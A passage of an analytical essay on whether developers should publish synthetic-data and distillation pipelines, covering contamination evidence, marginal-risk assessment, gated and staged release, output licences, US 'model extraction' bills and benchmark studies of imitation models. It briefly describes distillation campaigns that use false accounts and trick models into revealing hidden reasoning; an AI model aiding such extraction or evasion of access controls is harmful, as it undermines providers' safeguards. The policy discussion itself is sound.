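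Companies have a commercial motive for holding pipelines back, and they hardly hide it. That motive doesn't affect whether copies escape monitoring or whether anyone can recall them. Shevlane and Dafoe, academics at Oxford with no model to sell, argued for caution six years before Anthropic's accusation. The motive matters more where the companies are the main source of evidence, as they are on who ran the distillation campaigns and how large they were. It is also a reason to check that a company withholds only what the safety argument covers. Toner accepts that training recipes and full datasets are commercially sensitive, but argues that companies should still disclose the results of safety tests, the goals they train models to pursue and why they think their precautions are sufficient.

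### Does the argument condemn most machine-learning research?

Proponents of holding pipelines back don't want to prohibit the whole field of machine learning, although an argument against making abilities easier to obtain seems to do so, since almost every advance has that effect. Shevlane and Dafoe count only the effects on misuse, and say that the wider benefits of a publication can outweigh the harm to security. Seger and colleagues hold that open release has done more good than harm for most software and AI so far. Casper and colleagues, who stress that released weights spread irreversibly, want more openness about research methods. On this reading, a pipeline that generates school arithmetic problems raises no concern, but one that generates working attacks on software might if it greatly helped people who could not have built it.

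Two of Shevlane and Dafoe's rules are broader. One is that researchers should judge a whole line of work by what it may lead to, since others will remove the limitations of any single paper. By that standard, a general-purpose generator could be too risky to release even if it has been tested only on arithmetic, because little of it depends on arithmetic. The other is that researchers should ignore the likelihood that another group will soon publish the same thing, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

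That second rule makes sense for a field that can agree on a norm and keep to it. It is a poor guide for a single developer whose competitors will publish anyway, because withholding a pipeline then leaves the developer's users worse off without protecting anyone. The case against releasing a general-purpose pipeline therefore depends largely on whether other developers would hold theirs back too.

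## The case for publishing them

Supporters of publication doubt that withholding a pipeline keeps it from anyone powerful, because large developers already have their own. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that distillation is widespread in the post-training of this year's frontier models. Interconnects, the newsletter of Nathan Lambert, who helped build Ai2's Olmo models, describes several recipes. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft ran RL separately in three specialist areas, then used SFT on the resulting trajectories to combine the skills in one model. The Chinese developer of GLM-5 distils between its stages of RL. Companies like these lose little when someone else keeps a pipeline secret, and a hostile state could presumably hire people with the same skills. A university group often has no substitute for a published pipeline, but neither does a small criminal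 gang, so this argument answers only part of the case for restraint.

### Checking results and tracing faults

*Instella* (2025) describes a fully open model with 3 billion parameters. The paper notes that when a developer keeps its data and training pipeline private, outsiders cannot reproduce the model, struggle to check whether its training data included the test questions, and cannot properly study how the mix of data affects performance.

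Hidden contamination has already misled researchers. Several groups reported that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models got better at mathematics even when RL rewarded them at random. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a 500-problem version of the MATH test. The model completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newly released test, it completed none. The researchers then repeated the RL on newly generated arithmetic problems. Only correct rewards brought steady improvement, so they concluded that random rewards had mostly helped the model retrieve answers it had memorised. If Alibaba had published its training data, anyone could have searched it for the test questions first. Persona Hub's student started from Qwen2-7B, an older model that Wu and colleagues did not test,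 but its MATH score may be doubtful for the same reason.

Outsiders can catch some contamination without the training data, as Wu and colleagues did, and *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) provides a tool for auditing models from their outputs alone. But a word-for-word test would probably miss reworded questions, just as a word-matching filter would. *Gaperon* (2025) points out that, beyond such tests, people have to trust the developer. It also reports that a model deliberately trained on test questions matched the average score of leading models.

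Open weights solve only some of these problems. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) sorts research questions by the access they require. A closed model is enough to show that some system can do a task. Reliable comparisons between models require access to the weights, because a provider can change a closed model without notice and add hidden prompts and filters. Research on how training data shapes behaviour often also needs the data, or versions of the model saved during training. For example, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers can tell whether a model amplifies a bias only by comparing the model with its training data.

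A fault in a model trained on synthetic data can come from the prompt template, the teacher model or a lax filter. Suppose student models trained on the bus problems repeatedly leave out the passengers who board. A researcher could change the teacher, then tighten the filter, and see which change removes the fault, but this requires access to the generator as well as the finished student.

A published generator that relies on a closed teacher model can't be rerun if the provider retires that model, so the developer needs to publish the generated data along with the code. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which works towards fully open search agents, also raises the question of whether a model counts as fully open if a proprietary teacher wrote its data. Rounding differences between machines normally prevent anyone from proving that a model came from its declared recipe. *OPEN-1B* (2026) solves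 this problem for one model by fixing the order of every calculation, so anyone can replay a training step on a single ordinary machine and compare the results bit for bit.

### What researchers do with open models

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined how researchers use eight families of open-weight models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3. It reviewed up to 100 of the most-cited papers that named each family in the title or abstract, and found 242 distinct papers whose research needed the weights.

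| Use | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning for a task or subject | 67% |
| Examining the model's internals | 27% |
| Compressing the model | 27% |
| Other modifications | 16% |
| Continued pre-training | 8% |
| Combining models | 8% |
| Testing hardware | 1% |

Many papers did more than one of these. University researchers contributed to 87% of the papers and company researchers to half. CSET also examined 137 papers that used closed models, in which researchers did almost nothing but send prompts and study the replies. The main search found no paper that fine-tuned GPT-4 or Claude 3, so CSET searched separately and found eight that had fine-tuned older OpenAI models through the company's API. During the study, OpenAI cut the amount of fine-tuning data researchers could upload from 1 gigabyte to 512 megabytes.

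The study cannot show how often researchers need weights, because the team excluded papers that only prompted an open model. It also does not cover open training data, which none of the eight families has. The study is indirectly relevant to pipelines because they supply new data for training. Fine-tuning was the most common use, and 149 of the 174 papers that fine-tuned a model used new data.

One paper in the CSET study used published synthetic data to find a safety problem. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and answers written by an earlier OpenAI model. The data was harmless, but fine-tuning on it weakened the model's safety training.

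### Small teams and concentrated power

With open weights, a small team avoids the cost of pre-training, which Kapoor and colleagues put at about $6 million for Meta's Llama 2 family at early-2024 rental prices. The team still has to find good training examples. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that supervised fine-tuning datasets have reached about a million prompts, and that getting the prompts is now often the hardest part. A published generator lets anyone make prompts.

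Supporters also worry about who will control AI if only a few companies know how to build it. In July 2026, more than 200 organisations signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology in few hands. The letter is mainly about weights but also calls for public investment in shared datasets and tools. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, warns of "digital feudalism", in which everyone else rents essential tools from a handful of companies and cannot inspect or adapt them. Kapoor and colleagues add that the developer of a closed model alone decides what the model may do.

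Releasing a pipeline spreads this power less than releasing weights does. If the pipeline's generator depends on a closed teacher model, the teacher's owner can still raise prices or close accounts. The argument is stronger for generators that work well with open-weight teachers, though Kapoor and colleagues doubt that even open weights will weaken the control of the few companies that supply chips and computing power.

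Supporters of openness have their own interests. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, signed the letter within days, while Anthropic had not signed. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), Artzi observes that Nvidia profits when many customers train models and none is big enough to design its own chips. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, calls open models a "lifeline for academic research", including his own, but asks who will pay for them. Volunteers can write open-source software, but training a model takes expensive hardware and energy, and if the accusations of distillation are true, the closed companies are paying part of the cost.

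### Distillation as an ordinary research method

In *The distillation panic*, an Interconnects essay, Lambert argues that a campaign against distillation also threatens the many published pipelines that distil a stronger model. He does not object to stopping people who use false identities or trick a model into revealing its hidden reasoning. But he wants to call this jailbreaking or abuse, because the phrase "distillation attack" gives a bad name to a technique that nearly everyone uses. Ai2 distilled its Olmo models from a mixture of open and closed models, and Nvidia distilled its Nemotron models largely from Chinese open-weight ones. Elon Musk said in court that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's technology.

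Lambert also doubts that anyone could define distillation clearly in law. Suppose a developer uses a GPT model to write training data for a small program that converts PDFs into text. The program converts millions of documents, and the developer trains a new model on the results. It is hard to say whether GPT is that model's teacher.

He expects that Chinese companies would ignore an American prohibition, while Western academics and small companies would obey it. They would also suffer most if the rules made Chinese open-weight models legally risky to use, and he estimates that replacements would take at least six months. In *6 months to live for open models* (2026), he calls the campaign regulatory capture, meaning that a company is using regulation to shut out competitors. Anthropic would gain a good deal if the United States banned the Chinese developers it accuses. The analyst Ben Thompson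 instead proposes that the law forbid American companies from banning distillation in their terms of service (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Lambert's account of current practice is convincing, but his prediction is less certain. Anthropic and CNAS both accept ordinary distillation, and a rule confined to false accounts and jailbreaking would not affect most academics. Lambert's forecast has also changed. In *The distillation panic*, he expected legal uncertainty and paperwork rather than an outright ban on open models. By July 2026, in *6 months to live for open models*, he thought the American government would most likely ban or indefinitely delay open-weight models clearly more capable than GPT-5.5 or GLM-5.2. His worry about legal uncertainty has some basis, because providers' terms generally forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models. Companies have rarely enforced these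 terms, so researchers who distil closed models already depend on the companies' tolerance.

### Marginal risk, from weights to generators

Kapoor and colleagues judge whether a release is dangerous by measuring its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that already posed by closed models, web search and other tools. They illustrate their six-step method with examples that include fake sexual images of real people.

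1. Identify the threat and the people behind it. Here, they are individuals or online groups who target acquaintances and public figures.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. People already used Photoshop and face-swapping programs, and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 such images.
3. Describe the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove known images.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. People can fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, non-experts can then use the result, and several real cases have caused harm.
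5. Consider how easily society could defend itself. The models run on a phone, so nobody can recall them, but websites can remove versions made for this purpose.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. Better safeguards on future models will not stop people from misusing the old ones.

They conclude that the marginal risk is considerable. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged it low in February 2024, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the same models. They assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. That risk now needs to be reassessed, since even Lambert thinks there is probably reason to worry about Chinese laboratories distilling the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos model.

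Most of the steps change when a developer applies them to a generator. For example, someone could take a generator that writes coding tasks and adapt it to train a model to attack software.

| Step | What changes for a generator |
|---|---|
| Threat | The attacker also needs a teacher, a model to train, money and some skill, so fewer people qualify. |
| Existing risk | The baseline includes generators and datasets that are already public, as well as existing models. |
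| Existing defences | A closed teacher can refuse, and its provider can close accounts. An open-weight teacher offers neither protection. |
| Added risk | The developer has to train students and compare them, because the generator has no abilities of its own to test. |
| Ease of defence | Little changes once a student exists, but defenders can use the generator too. |
| Uncertainty | The risk grows with each new teacher, so the assessment goes out of date. |

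The comparison in the fourth step matters most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small open-weight model succeeds in 20% of test attacks, and that this rises to 45% after training on data from public tools and to 50% after training on data from the new generator. The generator adds 5 points, but a developer who compared the student only with the original model would report 30. If attackers can already run an open-weight teacher that succeeds 70% of the time, the student takes less compute to run but gives them no new ability. If the only such teacher is closed, the student is more worrying, because the provider can't monitor its use.

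This method favours publication when good substitutes exist, but it can miss cumulative risk. If 20 developers each publish a generator that adds 2 points, every release may look acceptable even if the total does not. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a US government report, warns that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen dangers. They also found that six of seven earlier studies of misuse had not completed all its steps, so those studies neither demonstrated added risk nor ruled it out.

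### Would a description be enough?

A sceptic can accept the benefits to research and still ask why developers should publish a working tool. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reproduces a standard checklist under which machine-learning authors can provide detailed instructions instead of code and data. Shevlane and Dafoe's point that code mainly helps less skilled people seems to support the sceptic's doubt.

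But less skilled people include many of the students and small companies that openness is supposed to help. A description also leaves out important details. Lambert reports that even the teams behind Olmo and OpenThoughts, another open project, have struggled to update their own recipes with the strongest teachers, because the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model. Outsiders with only a written summary would probably struggle more, and they couldn't search the data for leaked test questions.

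The objection is partly right. An auditor checking for contamination needs the generated data, which a developer can publish without the generator. Someone who wants to learn how a different filter or teacher would change the student needs the generator, or has to rebuild it. For a pipeline aimed at a dangerous skill, publishing a harmless sample of data and a description could therefore preserve some of the benefit to research while giving attackers less help.

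### Do attackers gain more than defenders?

Shevlane and Dafoe's doubt about defenders is harder to answer. Microsoft argues in its letter that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to find weaknesses and rehearse attacks. This is plausible for software, since defenders have better access to their own systems and can scan them at scale, as Kapoor and colleagues note. NTIA agrees that open models can help, but adds that many developers do their most effective defensive work internally, which limits what they gain from public tools.

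The reply fails for harms that have no good technical fix, such as the fake sexual images in Kapoor and colleagues' example. Brooks wants openness by default but would still allow restrictions on technology whose only plausible use is unlawful misuse. That exception would cover a generator built only to write fraudulent messages, but clearly not a generator for school arithmetic or a general-purpose one.

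## The case for release under conditions, and the licences and laws involved

Brooks's exception for tools with only unlawful uses does not cover the difficult cases, such as a coding generator that someone could adapt to write attacks. In such cases, a developer can publish most of the pipeline and attach conditions to the parts that carry real risk. Özcan and colleagues propose a similar system for model weights. Developers would test each model against shared standards, and most models would stay open to everyone. Models above a danger threshold would go only to vetted researchers, and only if the models had clear scientific value. Any model that could not be released safely would stay closed.

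The same idea might apply to pipelines as follows.

| Pipeline | Open to anyone | Open to vetted researchers only |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | Everything | Nothing |
| General coding tasks | The data, plus the generator if tests show it adds little to a student's skill at attacks | The generator, if it adds a lot |
| Working attacks on software | A description and a harmless sample | The task environments, the verifier and perhaps the generator |

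The middle row is the hardest to apply because nobody has agreed how much is "a lot". Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to set the thresholds with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. They also ask research funders to find out which components of an AI system add most to the risk. They suspect training data is one of them, because publishing it with a model makes the model easier to retrain for misuse.

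Tiers also achieve little if only some developers use them. In 2025, Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4 model might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Within weeks, DeepSeek openly released an update to its R1 model that scored higher on a general index of ability. Özcan and colleagues use this example to show how one company's release can undo another's caution. The comparison is loose, because the index did not measure knowledge of weapons and Anthropic keeps the weights of all its Claude models private anyway.

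### Staged release and delay

In a staged release, a developer publishes one part, watches what people do with it and then decides about the rest. This limits the damage from a misjudgement only if outsiders can't build the later stages from the first one. Releasing a small model first doesn't give them the weights of a larger one, but releasing a sample of a generator's output with its templates and code gives a competent team most of what it needs to make more, as Tencent's first release of personas did.

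Monitoring how people use the released code is also difficult. Nobody has to report what they do with it, so the developer learns mainly from published papers and public incidents. Criminals are the users least likely to appear in either. While the developer withholds part of the pipeline, researchers can't fully reproduce the results. If someone leaks that part, the developer can no longer control the release in stages.

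A developer can also delay release until the best open-weight models already have the ability that the pipeline gives small models. By then, the marginal risk is lower and defenders have had more time to prepare. The drawback is that researchers have to work with an old recipe and check results long after others have built on them.

A leak undermines delay less than it undermines the other options. If a developer plans to wait twelve months and a copy leaks after four, the developer has still had four months of protection. Delay suits a fixed dataset better than a generator, because a generator improves with each new teacher model and so may be more dangerous at the end of the wait than at the start.

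### Gated access

Özcan and colleagues base their proposal for vetted access on medical research. Scientists must apply for data from UK Biobank or dbGaP, an American archive of genetic and health records, and meet security standards to protect it. For less sensitive work, Özcan and colleagues suggest sandboxes, in which researchers use a model on someone else's computers without receiving its weights. A pipeline's developer could similarly let researchers change a filter or a teacher model, train a student model on the developer's machines and take away only the student's scores.

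This would keep out casual misusers and preserve much of the research. It would also be slow and expensive. Özcan and colleagues accept that developers would have to keep paying for infrastructure and monitoring. Students, independent researchers and people in countries with few recognised institutions would probably find it hardest to get approval, although they are among those open release helps most.

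Restricting access to vetted users protects a generator less well than it protects model weights. A prompt template may be only a few paragraphs long, so a vetted user could rewrite it from memory, which nobody could do with hundreds of billions of parameters. Once one user posts a copy, others can get it without applying, so the vetting only inconveniences honest applicants.

Verifiers and task environments are easier to protect, because the developer can run them on its own server. A researcher sends in a model's attempt and gets back a score. The developer would still need to limit the number of attempts, since anyone can use those scores as rewards in RL. Testing a model might take a few thousand attempts, whereas Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, used more than 30 million in the RL for its Inkling model. Narrower training can work with far fewer, so a limit would hinder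 misuse without ruling it out.

### Removing hazardous subjects

A developer can also publish a pipeline's data after deleting examples about weapons, attacks on software or other dangerous subjects. People then can't train on those examples directly, whether they use the original release or a copy.

The filter will miss some hazardous examples and delete some harmless ones. Suppose a dataset has a million examples, of which 10,000 are hazardous. A filter that catches 95% of these leaves 500 behind. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the harmless examples, it deletes 19,800, about twice the number of hazardous examples it removes. Many of the lost harmless examples would come from related subjects, such as medicine or software repair, so researchers who work on defences could lose the most.

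Filtering works only if the generator stays private or cannot produce the deleted material. Otherwise, someone can restore the dangerous subject by supplying their own seeds. The developer can add a check that rejects such seeds, but anyone with the code can delete it. Researchers are trying to build tamper-resistant safeguards into model weights, or to make models forget dangerous knowledge. Özcan and colleagues describe this work as promising but at an early stage. Neither method has an equivalent for a generator written as ordinary code and text.

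### Research-only licences

A licence can allow research and forbid everything else, as Tencent's did. This keeps law-abiding companies from using the pipeline commercially, which protects the developer's income more than it protects safety. The restriction has little effect on academics unless they work with companies, as many do, but a start-up may lose access altogether.

A licence does little to stop deliberate misuse, and even identifiable organisations with reputations to protect may ignore one. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Reuters report that Chinese researchers had used Meta's Llama model for military work, which Meta's licence prohibited. To enforce a licence on a dataset, the owner would have to discover the use, prove that a particular model was trained on the data and bring the user before a court. The first two steps are harder if the dataset leaks, because the owner no longer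 has a list of people who downloaded it.

### Who may train on whose outputs

The teacher model's owner may impose conditions too. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, customers own the models' output but may not use it to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products, except where OpenAI permits it. Under two exceptions in OpenAI's *Business Terms*, customers may train classifiers, which sort data into categories, if they don't distribute them, and may fine-tune OpenAI's own models. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* forbid customers from using its services to build a competing product or train a competing model.

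It isn't obvious what counts as competing with OpenAI. A company that sells a general assistant trained on GPT's answers clearly competes, but a university that gives away a small mathematics model may not.

It is also unclear how these terms apply to someone who publishes a dataset. OpenAI's customers own their outputs, but the clause on competing models restricts how they use them, without mentioning publication. Downloading the dataset does not create a contract with OpenAI. OpenAI could argue that a customer who publishes data designed to train rivals is using the output to develop competing models. Anthropic could argue that its customer was using Claude for that purpose from the start. Both arguments seem weaker against a researcher who released the data so that others could check a result.

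Companies rarely enforce these terms, but OpenAI's agreement lets it quickly suspend a customer who breaks them, without going to court. The agreement requires disputes to go to binding arbitration, so outsiders may never hear of them. It also caps a customer's total liability at what they paid over the previous year, so someone who spent $20,000 on answers in that time would normally owe no more than that. The cap doesn't apply to wilful misconduct, which might include knowingly training a competitor.

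Developers of open-weight models often permit uses of model outputs that OpenAI and Anthropic forbid. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence, and expressly allowed people to distil the model into others. Under its Open Model License, NVIDIA claims no ownership of a model's outputs, and in 2024 it promoted its Nemotron-4 340B models as tools for generating synthetic data. Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 prohibited using outputs to improve other large language models. From Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, Meta allowed this, but anyone who distributes the resulting model must put "Llama" at the start of its name.

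A pipeline's author can therefore avoid most of the legal uncertainty by choosing an open-weight teacher with a permissive licence. A dataset that mixes output from several teachers is harder to use without legal risk, because each teacher may come with its own conditions. The publisher can reduce this problem by labelling every example with the model that generated it.

### Inkling and the Kimi K2.5 data

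Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, its first general-purpose model, on 15 July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company's final phase of training had used data from open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

Thinking Machines Lab says it pre-trained Inkling from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, then began post-training with supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data from open-weight models, "including Kimi K2.5". This step took a small fraction of the computing power, and most of the rest of post-training was reinforcement learning. Inkling scored about the same as K2.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, at 77.6% against 76.8%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a computer's command line, it scored 63.8% against K2.5's 51.3%. These scores don't show how much K2.5's data helped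 Inkling, because the company hasn't published a comparison with a version trained without the synthetic data.

An American company could openly use a Chinese model as a teacher for Inkling because Moonshot had published the model's weights. Using Claude or GPT instead would probably have broken the provider's terms, since Inkling is a general-purpose model that competes with both.

The origins of the data may be less simple than the licence. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that the American government has accused Moonshot of distilling American models. If K2.5 learned from Claude, some of Claude's abilities may have reached Inkling through it, without Thinking Machines Lab ever prompting Claude. Those abilities could then pass to other models. Willison (2026) notes in *Inkling* that the model has an Apache 2.0 licence, which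 is also permissive, and the company recommends a smaller version, Inkling-Small, for generating synthetic data for other models.

In July, Thinking Machines Lab was still testing Inkling-Small and promised to publish its weights when the tests were complete. That is a staged release with a stated condition, although the company did not say what test results would stop the release.

### What the American measures would reach

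The American measures on distillation mainly target people who abuse access to a closed model. None would prohibit publishing a generator or dataset in itself.

| Measure | Status | Someone who abuses an API | Someone who publishes a generator or dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8283 | Not law by mid-November 2026 | Yes, if foreign | Not for publishing it |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | House bill, announced in October 2026 | Only through voluntary guidance for companies | Not directly, though the definition of an attack will matter |
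| White House memorandum NSTM-4 | Issued in April 2026 | Indirectly, through government policy | No direct rule |

The most forceful of these is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283. As introduced on 15 April 2026, the bill would create penalties for a "model extraction attack". The term covers unauthorised extraction of a closed American model's abilities in order to train or improve another model, if the person does any one of three things:

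- gets around access controls, identity checks or regional blocks
- uses false or unauthorised credentials
- breaks terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs for training

Officials could infer a person's purpose from the volume of prompts, their focus on particular abilities, coordinated use of several accounts or a link with another model's development schedule. The State Department would have to identify the attackers within 180 days of the bill becoming law, and it would publish a list of them. A government committee would decide whether to add later offenders to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. The president could freeze attackers' American assets.

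Under the third condition, a company could widen the bill's reach by adding a ban on training to its contract terms, or narrow it by removing one. The bill is aimed mainly at China and Russia, but its definition of an "entity of concern" also includes any other foreign person who carries out an attack. A French university that used an honest account to train a competing model on GPT's answers could therefore face sanctions, while an American university that did the same would risk action only from OpenAI. Such a case seems unlikely, because sanctions are optional and the bill describes authorised training as a legitimate research method, but a cautious university might still avoid the risk.

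The definition leaves a large gap for published data. If a foreign group breaks a provider's terms to build a training set, its queries could count as an attack, but publishing the results would add nothing to the offence. A company in China that downloads the dataset makes no queries, so it would seem to fall outside the definition even if it gets much of the same benefit. The bill also does not cover someone who writes a generator and runs it on an open-weight teacher, because it protects only closed models with American owners.

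The bill moved quickly at first. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* records a vote of 43 to 0 for an amended version. Its sponsor, Bill Huizenga, also tried to attach the whole Act to another measure in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. Hansen was still urging the government to pass the Act on 15 November.

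The Center for Data Innovation (2026) supports legislation because it doubts that existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets can stop large campaigns with links to a foreign state. But it wants targeted changes to H.R. 8283 so that the bill doesn't discourage legitimate research. One such change could limit the offence to using false credentials and evading controls, but then the bill wouldn't cover a foreign company that extracts a model's abilities through an account it opened honestly.

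The AI Cyber Defense Act, a House bill from one Republican and one Democrat, takes a milder approach. Johnson reports that it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among developers of open models. That definition could affect publishers even without legal force. A website that hosts datasets would have no reason to change its rules if the definition covered only false accounts and evasion, but it might start removing datasets to be safe if the definition covered any large set of outputs from a closed model.

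Pat Harrigan, the Republican sponsor, argues that rivals can deliberately stay six to twelve months behind American companies and copy their work for 5% to 10% of the cost. He told Johnson that these rivals could then overtake the American companies once the American market falters. Johnson reports no calculation behind the percentages. Guidance for API providers would not affect any savings that come from published pipelines.

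A day after the committee vote on H.R. 8283, the White House issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, in which Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities of distilling American models, according to Just Security. IAPS called for further policy to add specific accountability mechanisms and to address attackers' access to advanced chips. This suggests that the memorandum alone does little to punish anyone.

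### The European rule on training data

The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a summary of the content used to train it. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but not from this summary. The European Commission's template for the summary, published in July 2025, has a section on synthetic data in which developers must name the commercially available general-purpose models that generated it.

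The duty to provide a summary falls on the developer of the student model. Someone who publishes only a dataset or a generator does not have to provide one, because they have not placed a model on the market. Many developers of small student models will also be exempt. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies an existing model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on a million mathematics problems, as Tencent did, uses far less.

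The Act treats the risks of release separately. Özcan and colleagues explain that its voluntary code of practice encourages developers of open-weight models to focus on safeguards before release and on warning later users about risks, because models are hard to monitor once released. That advice would also suit a generator, but the code is written for model developers.

Where the summary does apply, it could make providers' terms easier to enforce. A developer who names a closed model as the teacher gives that model's owner evidence of a possible breach. One who names an open-weight teacher such as Kimi K2.5 has less to fear, but might still prefer not to disclose it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation* states that the company generates and uses synthetic data but names no teacher, although the company's announcement of Inkling names one. The document's headings closely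 follow the list in California's AB 2013, a law on training data that took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to disclose whether they used synthetic data, but not which model generated it.

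## Does an equal benchmark score mean equal ability?

Whether developers withhold a pipeline, publish it or attach conditions matters only if the data gives student models real ability. Tencent's student matched two versions of GPT-4 on MATH, but its developers tested it only on mathematics. If such students match a larger model on one test and little else, publishing their pipelines would spread less ability than readers might infer from the scores, and both criminals and universities would gain less from it.

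### How a score can mislead

A student model can score well on a benchmark because it has already seen the questions. *CoEval* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, to memorise 200 public science questions. It then scored 100% on them, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini at 84.5%. On 100 new questions of the same kind, it scored 74%, behind GPT-4o mini at 81%. The small model had still learned more than the memorised answers, since it had scored only 53% on the new questions before the training.

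Training data can also resemble the test closely without containing any of it. A student model that has practised thousands of problems about passengers boarding and leaving may solve more of them easily, then fail when a problem gives the final number and asks how many people were aboard at the start. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls targeting a benchmark this way "benchmaxxing", and uses "benchleaking" only for training on the test items themselves.

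When people judge the answers, a student model can score well by copying a strong model's tone and layout. In other cases, the skill is real but narrow. A small model has fewer weights in which to store facts, so it may handle fractions as well as a large model while knowing much less about the world.

### Copies of ChatGPT in 2023

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether open models could match ChatGPT through cheap imitation. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. About 70 paid raters compared the fine-tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote which answer. The raters judged about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

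Results were very different on tests with definite answers, such as Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about the kind of subject Wikipedia covers.

| Model | Before training (%) | After broad ChatGPT data (%) | After data resembling the test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT, for comparison | 31 | | |

The broad data made both models worse at these questions and didn't improve their coding or general knowledge. The students learned ChatGPT's style instead. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time before training and 81% of the time after. A second answer from ChatGPT was also a list in 83% of cases. The share of LLaMA's answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Raters without expert knowledge apparently took this confidence for accuracy, and GPT-4 made much the same mistake when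 the researchers used it as a judge.

The last column of the table shows that imitation worked better when it targeted a narrow task. Starting from ten examples, ChatGPT wrote 6,000 questions and answers in the style of the test, and training on these closed almost two thirds of the gap between the larger LLaMA model's score and ChatGPT's. Answer format may explain part of both changes. The test accepts only an exact answer, so learning to chat at length would lower a model's score, while practising short answers would raise it.

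Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation closes little of the gap outside the subjects its data covers, and that developers would gain more by improving the base model. They acknowledged that reinforcement learning or better ways of choosing prompts might change this.

### Reasoning data and the R1 students

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes a more successful attempt. It generated about 800,000 examples with its R1 model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and used them for supervised fine-tuning of open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta. It did not use reinforcement learning on these fine-tuned models.

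| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 | 38.9 |
| R1 student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| R1 student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| R1 student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

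AIME is an American mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions with four answer choices each, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. The smallest student beat GPT-4o in mathematics but scored far below it in science and programming. Its GPQA score was less than nine points above the 25% expected from guessing.

The MATH-500 column is weak evidence because DeepSeek built its 7-billion-parameter student from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which could complete more than half of those problems from memory, as Wu and colleagues found. AIME 2025 is a better test because it took place after DeepSeek had released the student models. The student averaged 38.0% on it, while GPT-4o solved two of the 15 problems on one of that year's two exams, so the student's lead over GPT-4o in competition mathematics was real.

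The teacher's examples also gave the students something they could not easily have learned through RL alone. When DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model with more than 10,000 steps of RL and no teacher, the model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the distilled student.

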